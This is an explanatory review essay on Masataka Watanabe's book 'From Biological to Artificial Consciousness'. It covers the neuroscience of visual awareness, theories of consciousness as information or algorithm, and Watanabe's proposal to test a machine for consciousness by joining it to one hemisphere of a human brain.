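# Masataka Watanabe's "From Biological to Artificial Consciousness"

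## The book and the brain experiments it starts from

Masataka Watanabe's *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness* (Springer, May 2022, 170 pages) is a popular-science book about how the brain gives rise to consciousness, whether a machine could be conscious, and how to test whether one is. Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, proposes that consciousness comes from an algorithm the brain runs, and that a person could test a machine for consciousness by connecting it to their own brain.

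Watanabe took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo's School of Engineering in 1998 and at first worked only on theory. *At the edge of awareness* (2012), an article from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute where he was a visiting researcher, attributes his move into experiments to a sabbatical year at the California Institute of Technology and the collaborations that followed. He also spent a decade at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, where Nikos Logothetis, whom he calls his scientific mentor, ran a department.

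The Japanese original, *Nō no ishiki, kikai no ishiki* ("Brain consciousness, machine consciousness"), was published in 2017 by Chuokoron-Shinsha in Tokyo. Tony Gonzalez translated the English edition, which is longer, mainly because it adds a design for a brain-machine interface, a device that reads signals from the brain and writes signals into it. In an interview with Tada (2022) for the official website of the *Dragon Ball* manga, Watanabe said that the new design should reproduce the number and quality of the nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain.

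The book has six chapters between an introduction and an afterword. The first three are "The Mystery of Consciousness", "Pursuing Consciousness in the Brain" and "Manipulation Experiments as the Key to Consciousness Research". Watanabe turns to theory in the next two, "The Quest for Natural Laws of Consciousness" and "Is Consciousness Information or Algorithm?". A natural law here means a basic rule linking neural activity to experience. The last chapter, "Brain Consciousness and Machine Consciousness", extends the discussion to machines.

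### Subjective experience and the hard problem

Watanabe uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, or what it is like to see, hear or think. He explained the idea to Tada by comparing the human brain with a modern digital camera. Both can detect a face and focus on it, so they are alike in function, but when the brain does this, a person also has the experience of seeing the face.

Watanabe assumes that a radio, which is an electrical circuit, has no experience. A slice of brain under a microscope also turns out to be an electrical circuit, and nothing in its wiring gives a reason to expect experience. Yet each of us knows from our own case that the experience is there. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies brain activity at all. Engineers can already explain fully how a camera detects faces without referring to experience, so a similar explanation of how the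 brain detects them would not solve the problem.

No recording of neurons can answer that question directly, but experiments can separate the neural activity that accompanies experience from the activity that occurs without it.

### Binocular rivalry

To do the sorting, an experimenter needs a case where what a person sees changes while the light entering the eyes stays the same, such as binocular rivalry. The experimenter shows vertical stripes to the left eye and horizontal stripes to the right eye, at the same place in the visual field. For a few seconds the viewer sees only the vertical stripes, rather than a grid. Then the horizontal stripes appear at one spot in the patch and spread across it like a wave, until they are all the viewer sees. A few seconds later the vertical stripes return.

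The timing is irregular, and the viewer has little control over it. Blake and Logothetis (2002) describe a nineteenth-century quarrel about this between Hermann von Helmholtz, who believed he could keep one picture in view by attending hard to it, and Ewald Hering, who attributed that to eye movements. Later work partly supported both. Practised viewers can shift the timing by attending, but the picture they are trying to hold eventually disappears anyway.

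The hidden picture still has effects. After staring at tilted lines for a minute or so, people see upright lines as leaning the other way. This after-effect reaches full strength even if rivalry hides the tilted lines for much of that time. Some part of the visual system must therefore register the tilt of lines the person does not see.

To find that part, Logothetis and his co-workers recorded from single neurons in monkeys. Monkeys cannot describe what they see, so the researchers trained them to report it with levers (Logothetis, 1998, *Single units and conscious vision*). In one version, a monkey held the left lever when it saw a sunburst pattern, held the right lever when it saw another figure, such as an animal, and let go of both when it saw a blend of the two. The researchers mixed periods of rivalry with ordinary pictures that had a known right answer, and gave juice only when the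 monkey completed a whole observation period correctly. The alternations the monkeys reported also had the same statistical pattern as those reported by humans. Both facts make it likely that the monkeys were reporting what they saw rather than just pulling levers.

During rivalry, the firing of some neurons rose and fell with the monkey's reports. In the first two areas of the visual cortex combined, V1 (the primary visual cortex, which receives the signals from the eyes) and V2, about 20% of neurons did this. The share was 38% in V4, which processes form and colour, and about 40% in V4 and the motion area MT combined. It was about 90% in the visual areas of the temporal lobe, where neurons respond to whole objects and faces.

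Watanabe concludes from these recordings that what the brain processes differs from what a person experiences, because the visual cortex processes both pictures whether or not the animal sees them. This seems right for the early areas, where about four in five neurons kept firing regardless of what the monkey saw. The remaining fifth are harder to interpret. Logothetis could not say whether they help produce what the monkey sees or only reflect feedback from higher areas, where the choice between the pictures has already been made.

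### The 2011 experiment on V1

Brain scans of people conflicted with the monkey recordings, which made the question about V1 more pressing. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity indirectly, through blood oxygen levels. *Neural processing of visual information under interocular suppression*, a survey of this research by Sterzer, Stein and colleagues (2014), describes scans in which the V1 signal fell sharply when people stopped seeing a picture during rivalry. In some scans, it fell as far as if the picture had been taken away.

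Watanabe suspected that attention caused the discrepancy. A picture that comes into view also attracts attention, and attention by itself raises activity in V1. Boynton (2011), in *Spikes, BOLD, Attention, and Awareness*, suggested instead that the scanner signal might follow slower electrical fields more closely than neuronal firing, pick up late feedback, or add together effects too weak to show in single cells. Differences in design and interpretation might also explain the discrepancy.

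In *Attention but not awareness modulates the BOLD signal in the human V1*, Watanabe, Cheng and colleagues (2011) set out to vary awareness and attention separately. They controlled awareness with continuous flash suppression, in which a busy, constantly changing pattern shown to one eye keeps a fainter picture shown to the other eye out of sight for seconds or even minutes. The faint target picture was a patch of drifting stripes. The flashing pattern formed a ring around it, so the researchers could isolate the part of V1 that responded to the target. Volunteers saw both target and ring when the two were shown to the same eye, but saw only the ring when they were shown to different eyes, although the display as a whole contained the same elements.

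The researchers controlled attention through the task. In some trials volunteers attended to the target and reported whether they could see it. In others they followed a rapid series of letters elsewhere in the display. The choice of eye determined whether the target was visible, so the researchers didn't have to ask about it during the letter task. Asking would have drawn the volunteers' attention back to the target. Combining attention and visibility gave four conditions, including one in which volunteers attended to an invisible target, meaning that they attended to its location.

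Attention had a strong effect in all seven volunteers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Attention and awareness uncoupled* (2011), attending to the target almost doubled the V1 signal. Visibility made no statistically significant difference. Watanabe had expected visibility to have at least the small effect that the monkey recordings showed, and told RIKEN that three years earlier he would not have believed the result.

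Many researchers at the time thought of consciousness as a function spread through the whole visual system, including V1. That view is hard to maintain if V1 responds the same way to a seen and an unseen target. The alternative is that only certain areas, neurons or patterns of activity are involved in conscious vision. Watanabe calls this the modern homunculus model, after the old notion of a little man inside the head, and he said that the data could mean it is true. Christof Koch also welcomed the result. He and Francis Crick had proposed in 1995 that neurons in V1 do not contribute directly to visual consciousness, because in macaques they have no direct connection to the frontal lobe. In *Consciousness Does Not Reside Here*, published in Scientific American, Koch took the experiment as evidence for the proposal but granted that the argument from connections remained open.

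All this rests on not finding an effect, and a small experiment can miss one. Two years later, Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger used a very similar display in *Continuous flash suppression modulates cortical activity in early visual cortex* and found the effect, with about 250 trials per condition compared with about 90 for Watanabe's group. V1 responded no more than it did to the flashing pattern alone when the target was hidden, but significantly more when the target was visible.

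Sterzer and colleagues side with the later study and add two criticisms of the earlier one. Volunteers had to sort targets into visible and invisible, so they may have called a target invisible when they could still faintly see it. The researchers also mixed a few visible targets into each invisible block and a few invisible targets into each visible block, which would have shrunk any difference between the blocks. Even so, Sterzer and colleagues point out that the effect of visibility in V1 is modest compared with that of attention and with the effect of the same kind of suppression in higher areas. Visibility therefore seems to affect V1, though the effect may still be small.

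It is also unclear whether the effect reflects awareness itself. Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger found a similar drop with higher-contrast targets, which the flashing pattern did not fully hide. They suggest that the pattern reduces V1's response to the target at an early stage, and that this makes the target invisible. V1 would then help determine what reaches awareness, much as the eye does, without its activity being part of the experience. *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex* (Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues, 2014) offers some support for this. It reports a small but significant change in macaque V1 under a related kind of suppression, in both awake and anaesthetised animals. An anaesthetised monkey presumably sees nothing, so a change that also occurs under anaesthesia is unlikely to be a sign of seeing.

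Newer recordings show a much larger effect of the flashing pattern. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding*, imaged about 3,000 orientation-sensitive V1 neurons in two awake macaques. Showing a flashing pattern to the other eye cut the neurons' tuned response to a striped target by 84% in the first monkey and 61% in the second. Neurons driven mainly by the eye with the flashing pattern lost their tuning altogether. A classifier using the remaining activity still identified which of twelve orientations the stripes had, with 82% accuracy for the first monkey and 90% for the second, against 8% by chance.

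These figures do not directly overturn the 2011 result, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared a target shown with the flashing pattern to one shown without it, whereas Watanabe's group kept the pattern on throughout and moved it from one eye to the other. The monkeys also did not report what they saw and had no task to control their attention. But it is no longer plausible that V1 activity stays almost unchanged when flash suppression hides a picture.

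### From recording activity to changing it

More scanning would not have settled the matter. Suppose a neuron fires whenever a monkey reports seeing a face. The recording would look the same whether the neuron was part of the activity that produces the experience, an earlier process that selects which picture the monkey sees, or a later one that prepares the lever pull.

Manipulation experiments can show more than recordings because the experimenter changes the neural activity while keeping the picture the same. If the subject still sees the face after someone silences the neurons, their activity only accompanied the experience. If the face disappears, the neurons were doing something the experience needed. That is a good reason to rank such experiments above recordings, as Watanabe does in the title of his third chapter.

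Watanabe has worked on manipulation experiments in mice. One of them, reported in *Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex* (Saeedi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), came out two years after the English edition, with Watanabe as senior author. It used an illusion to study V1 again. The mice saw sets of thin white circles on a black background, with short stretches of each circle in grey. To human viewers, the grey seems to leak into the empty space and form drifting bars that look darker than the black around them. For comparison, the mice also saw real drifting bars, and a version with extra circles that abolish the illusion by stopping the grey from leaking.

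Of 520 neurons recorded in V1, 57% responded to both the real and the illusory bars. They did not respond to the version that blocks the illusion, although the grey segments changed in the same way. The response to illusory bars took about 99 milliseconds, compared with 66 for real bars. This delay would make sense if the signal had to travel to higher visual areas and back.

The researchers tested this by switching off part of the route. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light by giving them an extra gene. They chose inhibitory cells in two higher visual areas, so blue light from a thin fibre made those cells quieten their neighbours. With the higher areas inhibited, V1 responded less to the illusory bars and about as much as before to the real ones. The effect is not statistically strong (p = 0.04), and it comes from 85 neurons, fewer than half of which responded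 to the illusion in the first place.

This complicates the 2011 finding. Activity in mouse V1 follows how bright something looks to people, as well as how much light it gives off, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that V1 has nothing to do with appearances. Both findings could hold if V1 receives the results of processing in higher areas, as the inhibition result suggests. Watanabe's group has made a stronger claim in another mouse study, which he cited in the abstract of a 2020 lecture at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST's *Career Exploration*, 2020). According to its title, mouse V1 is not part of the reverberating circuits critical for visual perception. The study was in revision then, and the laboratory's publication list (the University of Tokyo's *研究業績*) still shows it as in revision.

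The mice's pupils widened at the illusory dark bars and narrowed at the real, brighter ones. This is consistent with the mice seeing the illusion, but Saeedi and colleagues treat it as indirect evidence. The inhibition experiment shows that the firing of V1 neurons changed, but not that the mice stopped seeing the illusion. The researchers also could not target only the cells in higher areas that respond to the same part of the visual field as the recorded V1 neurons. The light changed the activity of most cells they recorded in those areas, increasing it in some and decreasing it in others.

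People can say what they see, but researchers can't make a healthy person's visual cortex sensitive to light. Even with better tools, silencing part of the brain would show only whether experience needs it. Blindfolding someone also stops them seeing, but that doesn't show that the eyes produce experience. To find out what does, a researcher would have to separate the candidates, for instance by keeping the firing of the neurons while changing the computation it carries out, and then check whether the experience survives. Watanabe argued in the 2020 lecture that testing a natural law of consciousness calls for analysis by synthesis, which means finding out how something works by trying to build it and testing the result. Experimenters can damage a living brain, stimulate it or temporarily silence parts of it, but they can't rebuild it in this way.

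## Whether consciousness is information or an algorithm

Learning what consciousness is by building it requires a hypothesis about what to build, and Watanabe develops his in chapters 4 and 5. He argues that a science of consciousness may start from a natural law that researchers test without deriving it from anything deeper. He chooses a law that links experience to an algorithm rather than to information.

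### The argument from natural laws

Watanabe's example of a natural law is the constant speed of light. Light passes an observer at the same speed whether the observer is moving towards its source or away from it. In 1905 Einstein assumed this without explaining it and worked out the consequences, which physicists then checked. In *Rethinking our consciousness*, a 2022 interview with Research Features, Watanabe said that every scientific theory, traced back far enough, ends in laws like this. Scientists should therefore expect a theory of consciousness to need one too. He said the hard problem will "vanish into thin air" once they accept that.

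An obvious objection is that such a law only restates the problem. Suppose the law is that a certain kind of neural activity always comes with experience. People puzzled by the hard problem already accept that some kind of neural activity does, and want to know why. Watanabe answers, here and in *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), that all science rests on natural laws, so a law of consciousness may bridge the gap that some philosophers consider unbridgeable. Few people would say, for example, that physics has failed because it cannot explain why the speed of light is constant.

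That is a fair reply, but the comparison with physics is inexact. The basic laws of physics concern simple things, whereas a law of consciousness would apply to huge arrangements of neurons. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected in 1959 that such a law would be unlike anything else known to science. The constancy of the speed of light also has many consequences unrelated to why people first believed it, but a law that pairs a brain process with experience might predict only that pairing.

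Watanabe arguably replaces the hard problem rather than making it vanish. David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the problem, also proposes basic laws linking physical processes to experience, because he thinks no purely physical explanation will work. On this view, the question of why there is experience at all has no further answer, and scientists can work on finding out which law is true.

Researchers need a way to test proposed laws of consciousness. Watanabe's model is Arthur Eddington, who tested Einstein's theory during the solar eclipse of 1919 by measuring how far the sun bent starlight. The equivalent for consciousness is analysis by synthesis, in which researchers would build a machine that satisfies a proposed law and test whether it has experience. Watanabe would do this test by connecting the machine to a person's brain. He compares working without such a test to developing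 an aircraft on the moon, where no prototype could fly because there is no air.

### Two laws about information

Chalmers suggests that the law concerns information. In his sense, a thing carries information if it can be in different states and the differences have effects. A light switch carries one bit, because it can be up or down and the lamp responds. Chalmers proposes that information has two sides, one physical and one experiential. His main example is colour. People can arrange the colours they see along three dimensions, such as hue, saturation and brightness, and the visual system also encodes colour along three dimensions. His proposal would explain this match, because the same information would appear both as neural activity and as experience.

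But information in this sense is everywhere. A thermostat has three relevant states: too cold, too hot and about right. Chalmers is prepared to accept that it might have some extremely simple experience. Many readers will take this as a reason to look for a narrower law.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi bases his integrated information theory on two features of experience. Each experience is specific, since it differs from countless others a person could have had, and it is unified, since nobody sees the left half of a scene separately from the right. He concludes that a conscious system must have many possible states and that its parts must depend on each other. Tononi measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi), which is roughly how much a system as a whole determines about its own past and future states beyond what its parts determine separately. A camera sensor with a million light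 detectors can be in an enormous number of states, but each detector works alone. Cutting the sensor in two wouldn't change what either half does, so the Φ of the whole is zero.

In this theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causes, regardless of the program it runs. In Scientific American's *What Does It ‘Feel’ Like to Be a Chatbot?*, Christof Koch, who supports the theory, points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm, because the program lacks the power to turn vapour into drops. Koch thinks that causal power must likewise be built into a conscious machine. A neuromorphic computer, with circuits physically wired like neurons, could then be conscious, but a conventional computer could not. This conflicts with Watanabe's plans, which allow the machine to be a simulated network of neurons.

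Watanabe proposes that consciousness is an algorithm, meaning a procedure that neurons carry out. Binocular rivalry gives some reason to prefer this to information alone, because the visual cortex carries information about both pictures while the viewer sees only one. Information can therefore be in a person's brain without being in their experience. A pattern of firing also has no fixed meaning by itself. It could stand for a colour in one part of the brain and a sound in another, depending on how other neurons use it, and an algorithm includes that use.

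Both considerations count against the simplest version of the idea, in which a person experiences all the information in their brain. They don't rule out the rival theories, though. Chalmers could reply that information about the hidden picture has an experiential side that does not belong to the viewer, and Tononi's theory excludes information held outside the most integrated part of the brain.

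### The generative model

Watanabe's algorithm is a generative model, a system that uses an inner model of the world to predict what the senses will deliver and corrects that model when the prediction is wrong. MinD in a Device (2019), a company Watanabe co-founded, summarised this part of the 2017 book in an announcement to investors: the generative model creates a virtual reality inside the brain, which is what a person experiences, and while the person is awake, the senses keep it consistent with the outside world.

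The company credits the idea to two papers on the visual cortex. Visual areas form a rough hierarchy, and most connections between them run in both directions. In *On the computational architecture of the neocortex* (1992), the mathematician David Mumford suggested that a higher area uses the downward connections to send a lower area a reconstruction of what it should be receiving, and that the lower area sends back whatever the reconstruction did not predict.

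Mitsuo Kawato, Hideki Hayakawa and Toshio Inui described the loop in terms of optics a year later. Light turns a scene into an image, and they proposed that the downward connections imitate this step by turning an assumed scene into the image it would produce. The upward connections estimate the scene from the image. This estimate is quick but approximate, so signals go round the loop a few times until scene and image agree.

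For example, if a lamp of brightness 100 shines on a grey card that reflects half the light, the eye receives 50 units. The inner model already includes the card's reflectance, but it starts with an estimate of 40 for the lamp. It therefore predicts 20 units, which is 30 too few. It could then correct itself by adding this error to its estimate.

| Pass | Guess for the lamp | Predicted light | Light received | Error |
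|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| 3 | 85 | 42.5 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 46.25 | 50 | 3.75 |

The error halves on each pass, and the guess approaches 100. Adding the raw error is a crude way to get from the image back to the scene. If the upward path first doubled the error to undo the card's halving, a single correction of 60 would take the guess from 40 to 100.

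The model arrives at the lamp's brightness of 100, although the eye received only 50 units of light. The same 50 units could also have come from a lamp of brightness 50 shining on a perfectly white card, so the result depends on the model's assumption about the card. Watanabe's "virtual reality" is this kind of reconstruction on a much larger scale, with objects, depth and movement.

The model can also account for dreams. In the example, each correction could be the error multiplied by a weight, which is 1 when the person is awake and close to 0 during sleep. The model would then still produce a world while the person sleeps, but the senses would no longer constrain it. The guess for the lamp could drift to 300, perhaps because of a memory or random activity. Without the weight, closed eyes would count as a reading of zero, and the corrections would change the guesses until the model produced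 total darkness.

This is a good account of how dreams can be both vivid and wrong. It does not show that the generative model produces the experience, since a brain could use such a model to work out what is there while something else made the result conscious. The account also has a problem of scope, much like Chalmers's problem with the thermostat. A spreadsheet can run the loop in the table, so if prediction, error and correction are enough, the spreadsheet has a faint experience of a lamp. Otherwise, the law has to specify what else is needed, such as a certain richness or a model of space.

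Watanabe has changed his mind about the law before. In a 2014 talk at Berkeley, *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, given three years before the Japanese book, he divided neural activity into its average over time and the irregular fluctuations around that average. He proposed that the average carries the content of an experience and that the fluctuations are consciousness itself. Because the fluctuations are chaotic, a small change in one place affects the whole system, which he thought could explain why experience is unified. He acknowledged that the hypothesis conflicted with known physics, since it let the two halves of the brain combine what they saw without exchanging the information in the ordinary sense.

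His later descriptions of how to build a conscious machine retain traces of this. He told Research Features in 2022 that the hardest part would be tuning a simulated network until its activity was much like that of a mammalian brain, "full of complex noise". An algorithm that can run on different hardware shouldn't need the brain's noise. One explanation is that nobody knows the brain's algorithm in detail, so it is safer to copy the brain's activity closely and hope that this reproduces the algorithm. But a machine built that way would be a weak test of the theory, because if it were conscious, the cause could be the generative model, the noise or anything else the builders had copied.

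### A similar theory from Kanai

Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who runs the Tokyo company Araya, arrived at a similar idea by asking what consciousness is for. Like Watanabe, he assumes that consciousness follows natural laws and that something other than a brain could satisfy them. In a Japanese paper on building artificial consciousness, Kanai (2017) looked for what tasks that seem to require consciousness have in common. These tasks include planning, short-term memory, behaviour that goes beyond reflex, and trace conditioning. In trace conditioning, an animal or person learns that one event predicts another after a gap, such as a sound followed by silence and then a puff of air to the eye. The learner has to remember the sound after it stops.

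All of these tasks involve something that is not happening now. Kanai concluded that the function of consciousness is to generate sensory representations of such events from an internal model, typically events a few seconds in the past or future. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* (Kanai, Chang and colleagues, 2019) developed this into a general proposal. *The science of consciousness does not need another theory* (Wiese, 2020) explains their "information generation" as compressing information and then decompressing it, possibly after a delay and in a form adapted to the current purpose. Wiese also notes that they treat this ability as sufficient for consciousness.

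Both theories would count a machine with the right kind of generative model as conscious. Kanai's has the advantage of behavioural evidence, because researchers can check whether people manage the tasks without awareness. But that evidence concerns what consciousness helps people do, and concluding that anything able to do the same has experience requires a further assumption. Watanabe is more open about that assumption, since he calls it a natural law and asks for a test.

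### Replacing neurons one by one

Watanabe's method requires that something other than a biological brain can be conscious, because otherwise no machine could confirm any law. The best-known case for this possibility is Chalmers's argument from "fading qualia" in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Qualia are the qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The book also has a chapter on the possibility of artificial consciousness (MIT Technology Review, *Minds of machines*, 2023).

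Imagine that surgeons replace one neuron in a person's brain with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. They then replace the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. The person behaves the same throughout, because every remaining neuron receives the same signals as before. If the silicon brain has no experience, then experience must have disappeared during the replacements. It would be strange if replacing a single neuron had made it vanish. If it faded gradually, there was a stage at which the person saw only a dull pink but sincerely reported bright red. That person would be attentive and rational, yet completely wrong about their own experience. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the silicon brain is fully conscious.

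Replacing neurons with chips preserves only the wiring and the firing, so the argument supports Watanabe's assumption that the material does not matter. It gives much less support to the generative model, because the chips preserve every detail of how each neuron responds, including the information it carries and any irregular fluctuations. Someone could accept the argument and still doubt that a computer running the same algorithm with entirely different parts is conscious. Tononi's theory, for example, could allow experience in chips physically wired like neurons but not in a simulation of them.

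Wikipedia's article *Artificial consciousness* describes two replies to the argument. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen appeals to vagueness and holism. The boundary between being conscious and not being conscious may be vague, like that of baldness, so a gradual loss of consciousness need not be as odd as it sounds. And if experience depends on the brain's activity as a whole, it need not shrink in step with the number of neurons left. The neuroscientist Anil Seth denies that neurons can be perfectly replaced. Some neurons fire to clear away metabolic waste, so a chip that fired at exactly the same times would also need a metabolism, and silicon isn't suited to one.

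Seth's point seems right as engineering, but Chalmers can answer that a thought experiment only needs the replacement to be possible in principle. Mogensen's reply is more fundamental because it accepts the replacement. But it still implies that a person halfway through the replacement would insist that everything looks normal, and the strength of Chalmers's argument depends on how hard that is to believe.

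### Seth's case for a living body

Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* raises a more general objection to Watanabe's position. It distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. Functionalism is the view that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Computational functionalism adds that consciousness depends on the computation the system performs. Watanabe needs something like the second claim because he locates consciousness in an algorithm.

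An algorithm in the standard sense, which goes back to Alan Turing, is a finite set of rules for manipulating symbols. The rules specify the order of the steps but not their timing, so a computer could pause for a year between two steps and still run the same algorithm. Brains involve electric fields that vary continuously, chemicals that spread between cells, and precise timing, all of which digital computers can approximate but generally can't reproduce exactly. Some biological functions also need particular materials. A computer simulation of digestion, for example, can't break down food. If consciousness is like digestion in this respect, running the right algorithm will not produce it.

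Seth's alternative is that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not require life to be carbon-based, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, applies a related idea to mind uploading. If consciousness depends on the way a particular physical system uses up energy, copying the brain's organisation into a machine will not transfer consciousness.

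Seth agrees with Watanabe that the brain perceives by making predictions and correcting them, but he doubts that the predictions would bring experience without a body whose survival depends on them. Watanabe has said that if his artificial network turns out to need a body that interacts with its surroundings, he could give it a virtual one. That would supply movement and feedback, but it would not satisfy Seth, because a simulated metabolism would not keep anything alive. Seth presents his case as grounds for doubt, not as a proof. Brains do things that digital computers do not, but it doesn't follow that experience depends on any of them.

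### What the theory implies for present AI

Many of today's AI systems are generative models in the usual engineering sense, which is broader than Watanabe's and covers any system that learns the patterns in its data well enough to produce new examples. An image generator fits this definition, although it has no senses to correct it while it works. A large language model predicts the next piece of text, and training adjusts it according to its errors. In use, it mostly continues text that it has produced or been given, without using sensory input to correct a model of its surroundings. A robot that predicts what its camera will show next, and revises its model of the room when its prediction is wrong, comes much closer to what Mumford and Kawato described.

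Taken literally, then, the theory implies that a chatbot would probably not be conscious but such a robot might be. Watanabe has been more cautious. In *AI consciousness and neuroscientifically plausible “seamless” mind-uploading* (2023), his short answer to whether AI had already achieved consciousness was "probably not", though he said it would at some point, given substantial resources devoted to the purpose.

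Watanabe's later work suggests that he expects to reach artificial consciousness by a different route from AI companies. In *Creating Conscious Machines* he proposes to reconstruct the wiring of a human brain after death, then train a network that starts from that wiring to reproduce the brain's activity. His group has begun with the fruit fly. The University of Tokyo lists two 2025 conference papers by Nishiura, Toyoda and Watanabe on networks built from the fly's wiring. They trained one as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input, and reported that it reproduced certain cells' preference for movement in one direction. They trained the other to predict the future. These experiments apply the idea of the generative model to real wiring, but they can't show whether the networks experience anything.

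Other researchers also doubt that present systems are conscious, for different reasons. Chalmers told MIT Technology Review that in the 1990s he would have given a system like ChatGPT a good chance of being conscious, but he became more sceptical once such systems existed and people knew how they worked. In a 2023 report that Michael Pollan (2026) quotes, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues concluded that no current system was conscious and that there were no obvious barriers to building one that was. Seth points out that they reached this conclusion by assuming computational functionalism, which Watanabe wants to test.

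Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, considers the direct question intractable for now because researchers have no generally accepted theory of consciousness. The philosopher Tom McClelland is more pessimistic, saying in SciTechDaily's *We may never know if AI is conscious, says Cambridge philosopher* that a workable test is at best "an intellectual revolution away". Watanabe, however, believes he already has the design for such a test.

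## Testing a machine by joining it to a brain

Watanabe rules out judging a machine by its behaviour because of the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that looks and acts exactly like a person but has no experience. If such a being is possible, an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a machine has experience. In the interview with Tada, he applied this to androids in *Dragon Ball* that show fear in battle. Their maker may have programmed the display, or they may have learned to mimic fear.

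University of Tokyo's *Unraveling the Neural Mechanism of Consciousness via Development of Machine Consciousness* rules out testing a machine for consciousness either by observing it from outside or by studying its internal mechanisms. Because of the hard problem, a machine's wiring would give no more reason to expect experience than a brain's does. People judge each other to be conscious from behaviour, but they also know that other people have brains like their own.

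The remaining option is for someone to connect the machine to their own brain and see what happens. Watanabe presented the idea at a conference in Tucson in 2014 as a "Turing test for visual qualia", although Turing's test judges a machine from outside, by its conversation. He told Tada that he intends to be a subject himself, after experiments on animals.

### Sperry's patients and the design of the test

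Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga studied these "split-brain" patients in the 1960s. They relied on the fact that the right hemisphere receives visual information from the left of the point where a person is looking, while the left hemisphere, which also controls speech in most people, receives it from the right.

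de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, review the classic results. Patients could name an object that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the correct object with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. A patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but he couldn't say why. In another experiment Joe worked out a number shown on the left by guessing aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him. It looks as if one hemisphere knew the number and the other was guessing, though de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the number and had trouble saying it.

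Sperry concluded that these patients had two independent streams of consciousness. Watanabe must also assume that in an intact brain, each hemisphere produces the experience of its own half of the visual field, and the fibres between the hemispheres join the halves into one scene. He calls this arrangement "master-master" because neither hemisphere depends on the other for its own half.

For the test, engineers build an artificial right hemisphere that runs a candidate mechanism of consciousness, such as a generative model. Surgeons cut the fibres between a person's hemispheres and connect the left hemisphere to the machine, which receives the left half of the scene, presumably from a camera. The person looks straight ahead and notes whether the two halves appear as one scene. According to OIST's *Uploading Consciousness in 20 Years* (2020), the abstract of Watanabe's lecture there, a unified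 scene would show that the machine is conscious and that its consciousness is linked to the person's. Under the premise, the biological left hemisphere could not have produced the left half of the scene.

Watanabe's argument starts from Sperry's conclusion that the right hemisphere is conscious. Sperry inferred this from what the left hand did, which is the kind of evidence Watanabe rejects for machines. Watanabe can reply that the right hemisphere is part of a human brain and so deserves the benefit of the doubt, but his premise still depends partly on behaviour.

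### One trial

Suppose the person stares at a cross, and a red cup appears briefly on the left. The cup should be visible only to the machine's camera. Watanabe's full plan leaves the biological right hemisphere in the head. If the person's own eyes saw the cup, that hemisphere could pass partial information about it through deeper parts of the brain to the left hemisphere, which the person uses to answer.

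| What the person reports | What it would support | What it would not settle |
|---|---|---|
| A red cup on the left, in the same scene as everything else | The machine's signals led to an experience of the cup, or at least a belief in one | Whether the machine or the left hemisphere produced it |
| Something on the left, but no idea what | Some information crossed the interface | Whether the machine experienced a cup |
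| Nothing, but a correct guess that it was a cup | Information crossed without the person seeing anything | Whether the machine had an experience that stayed separate |
| Nothing, and guesses no better than chance | The person received no usable information | Whether the machine or the connection was at fault |

The third result would resemble blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 say they see nothing in part of the visual field but can often guess what is there. If the machine also controlled a robot arm, the arm might pick up the cup while the person denied seeing it. That would reproduce what Sperry saw, but a machine could pick up the cup without experiencing anything.

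Only the first report favours a conscious machine, and it has another explanation. The left hemisphere might receive signals about the cup from the machine and produce the whole experience itself, just as it uses signals from the eyes, which aren't conscious. People with damage to the right visual cortex normally can't see things on the left, so a healthy left hemisphere doesn't fill in the missing half unaided. But damaged cortex also stops sending signals to the left hemisphere, so these cases can't show what that hemisphere would do if the signals kept coming.

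### Watanabe's answer and its price

Watanabe addressed this in his 2014 talk at Berkeley. Unlike existing implants, his interface would imitate the natural connections between the hemispheres. He argued that detailed, authentic experience on the machine's side could then arise only if the machine itself were conscious, because the two hemispheres of a healthy brain do not exchange everything a person sees.

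He then described a case that would show it. The machine looks at two objects, such as cups in slightly different reds, that produce the same signals through the interface, and the person can still tell them apart by sight. But the left hemisphere has to do the reporting, and if it receives the same signals both times, nothing physical coming from the machine could make it describe the cups differently. As with his hypothesis about fluctuations, Watanabe accepted the conflict with known physics, and he thought such cases probably occurred in ordinary brains anyway.

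Few scientists will accept that, and without it the test has a serious problem. The person can report the difference between the cups only if it crosses the interface, but then the left hemisphere has the information it needs to produce the experience itself.

The problem is clearer if engineers record every pulse the machine sends while it looks at the cup, then switch the machine off and play back the recording. If the left hemisphere starts in the same state, it will respond in the same way, and the person will again report a cup in a unified scene, even though nothing behind the interface is processing a picture.

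Watanabe could insist that a left hemisphere never produces the left half of a scene. The person would then be sincerely wrong about seeing the cup during the playback, like the person in Chalmers's thought experiment who reports bright red while seeing dull pink. The 2020 abstract makes the test depend on the master-master premise, which it describes as widely believed, and doesn't mention violating physics.

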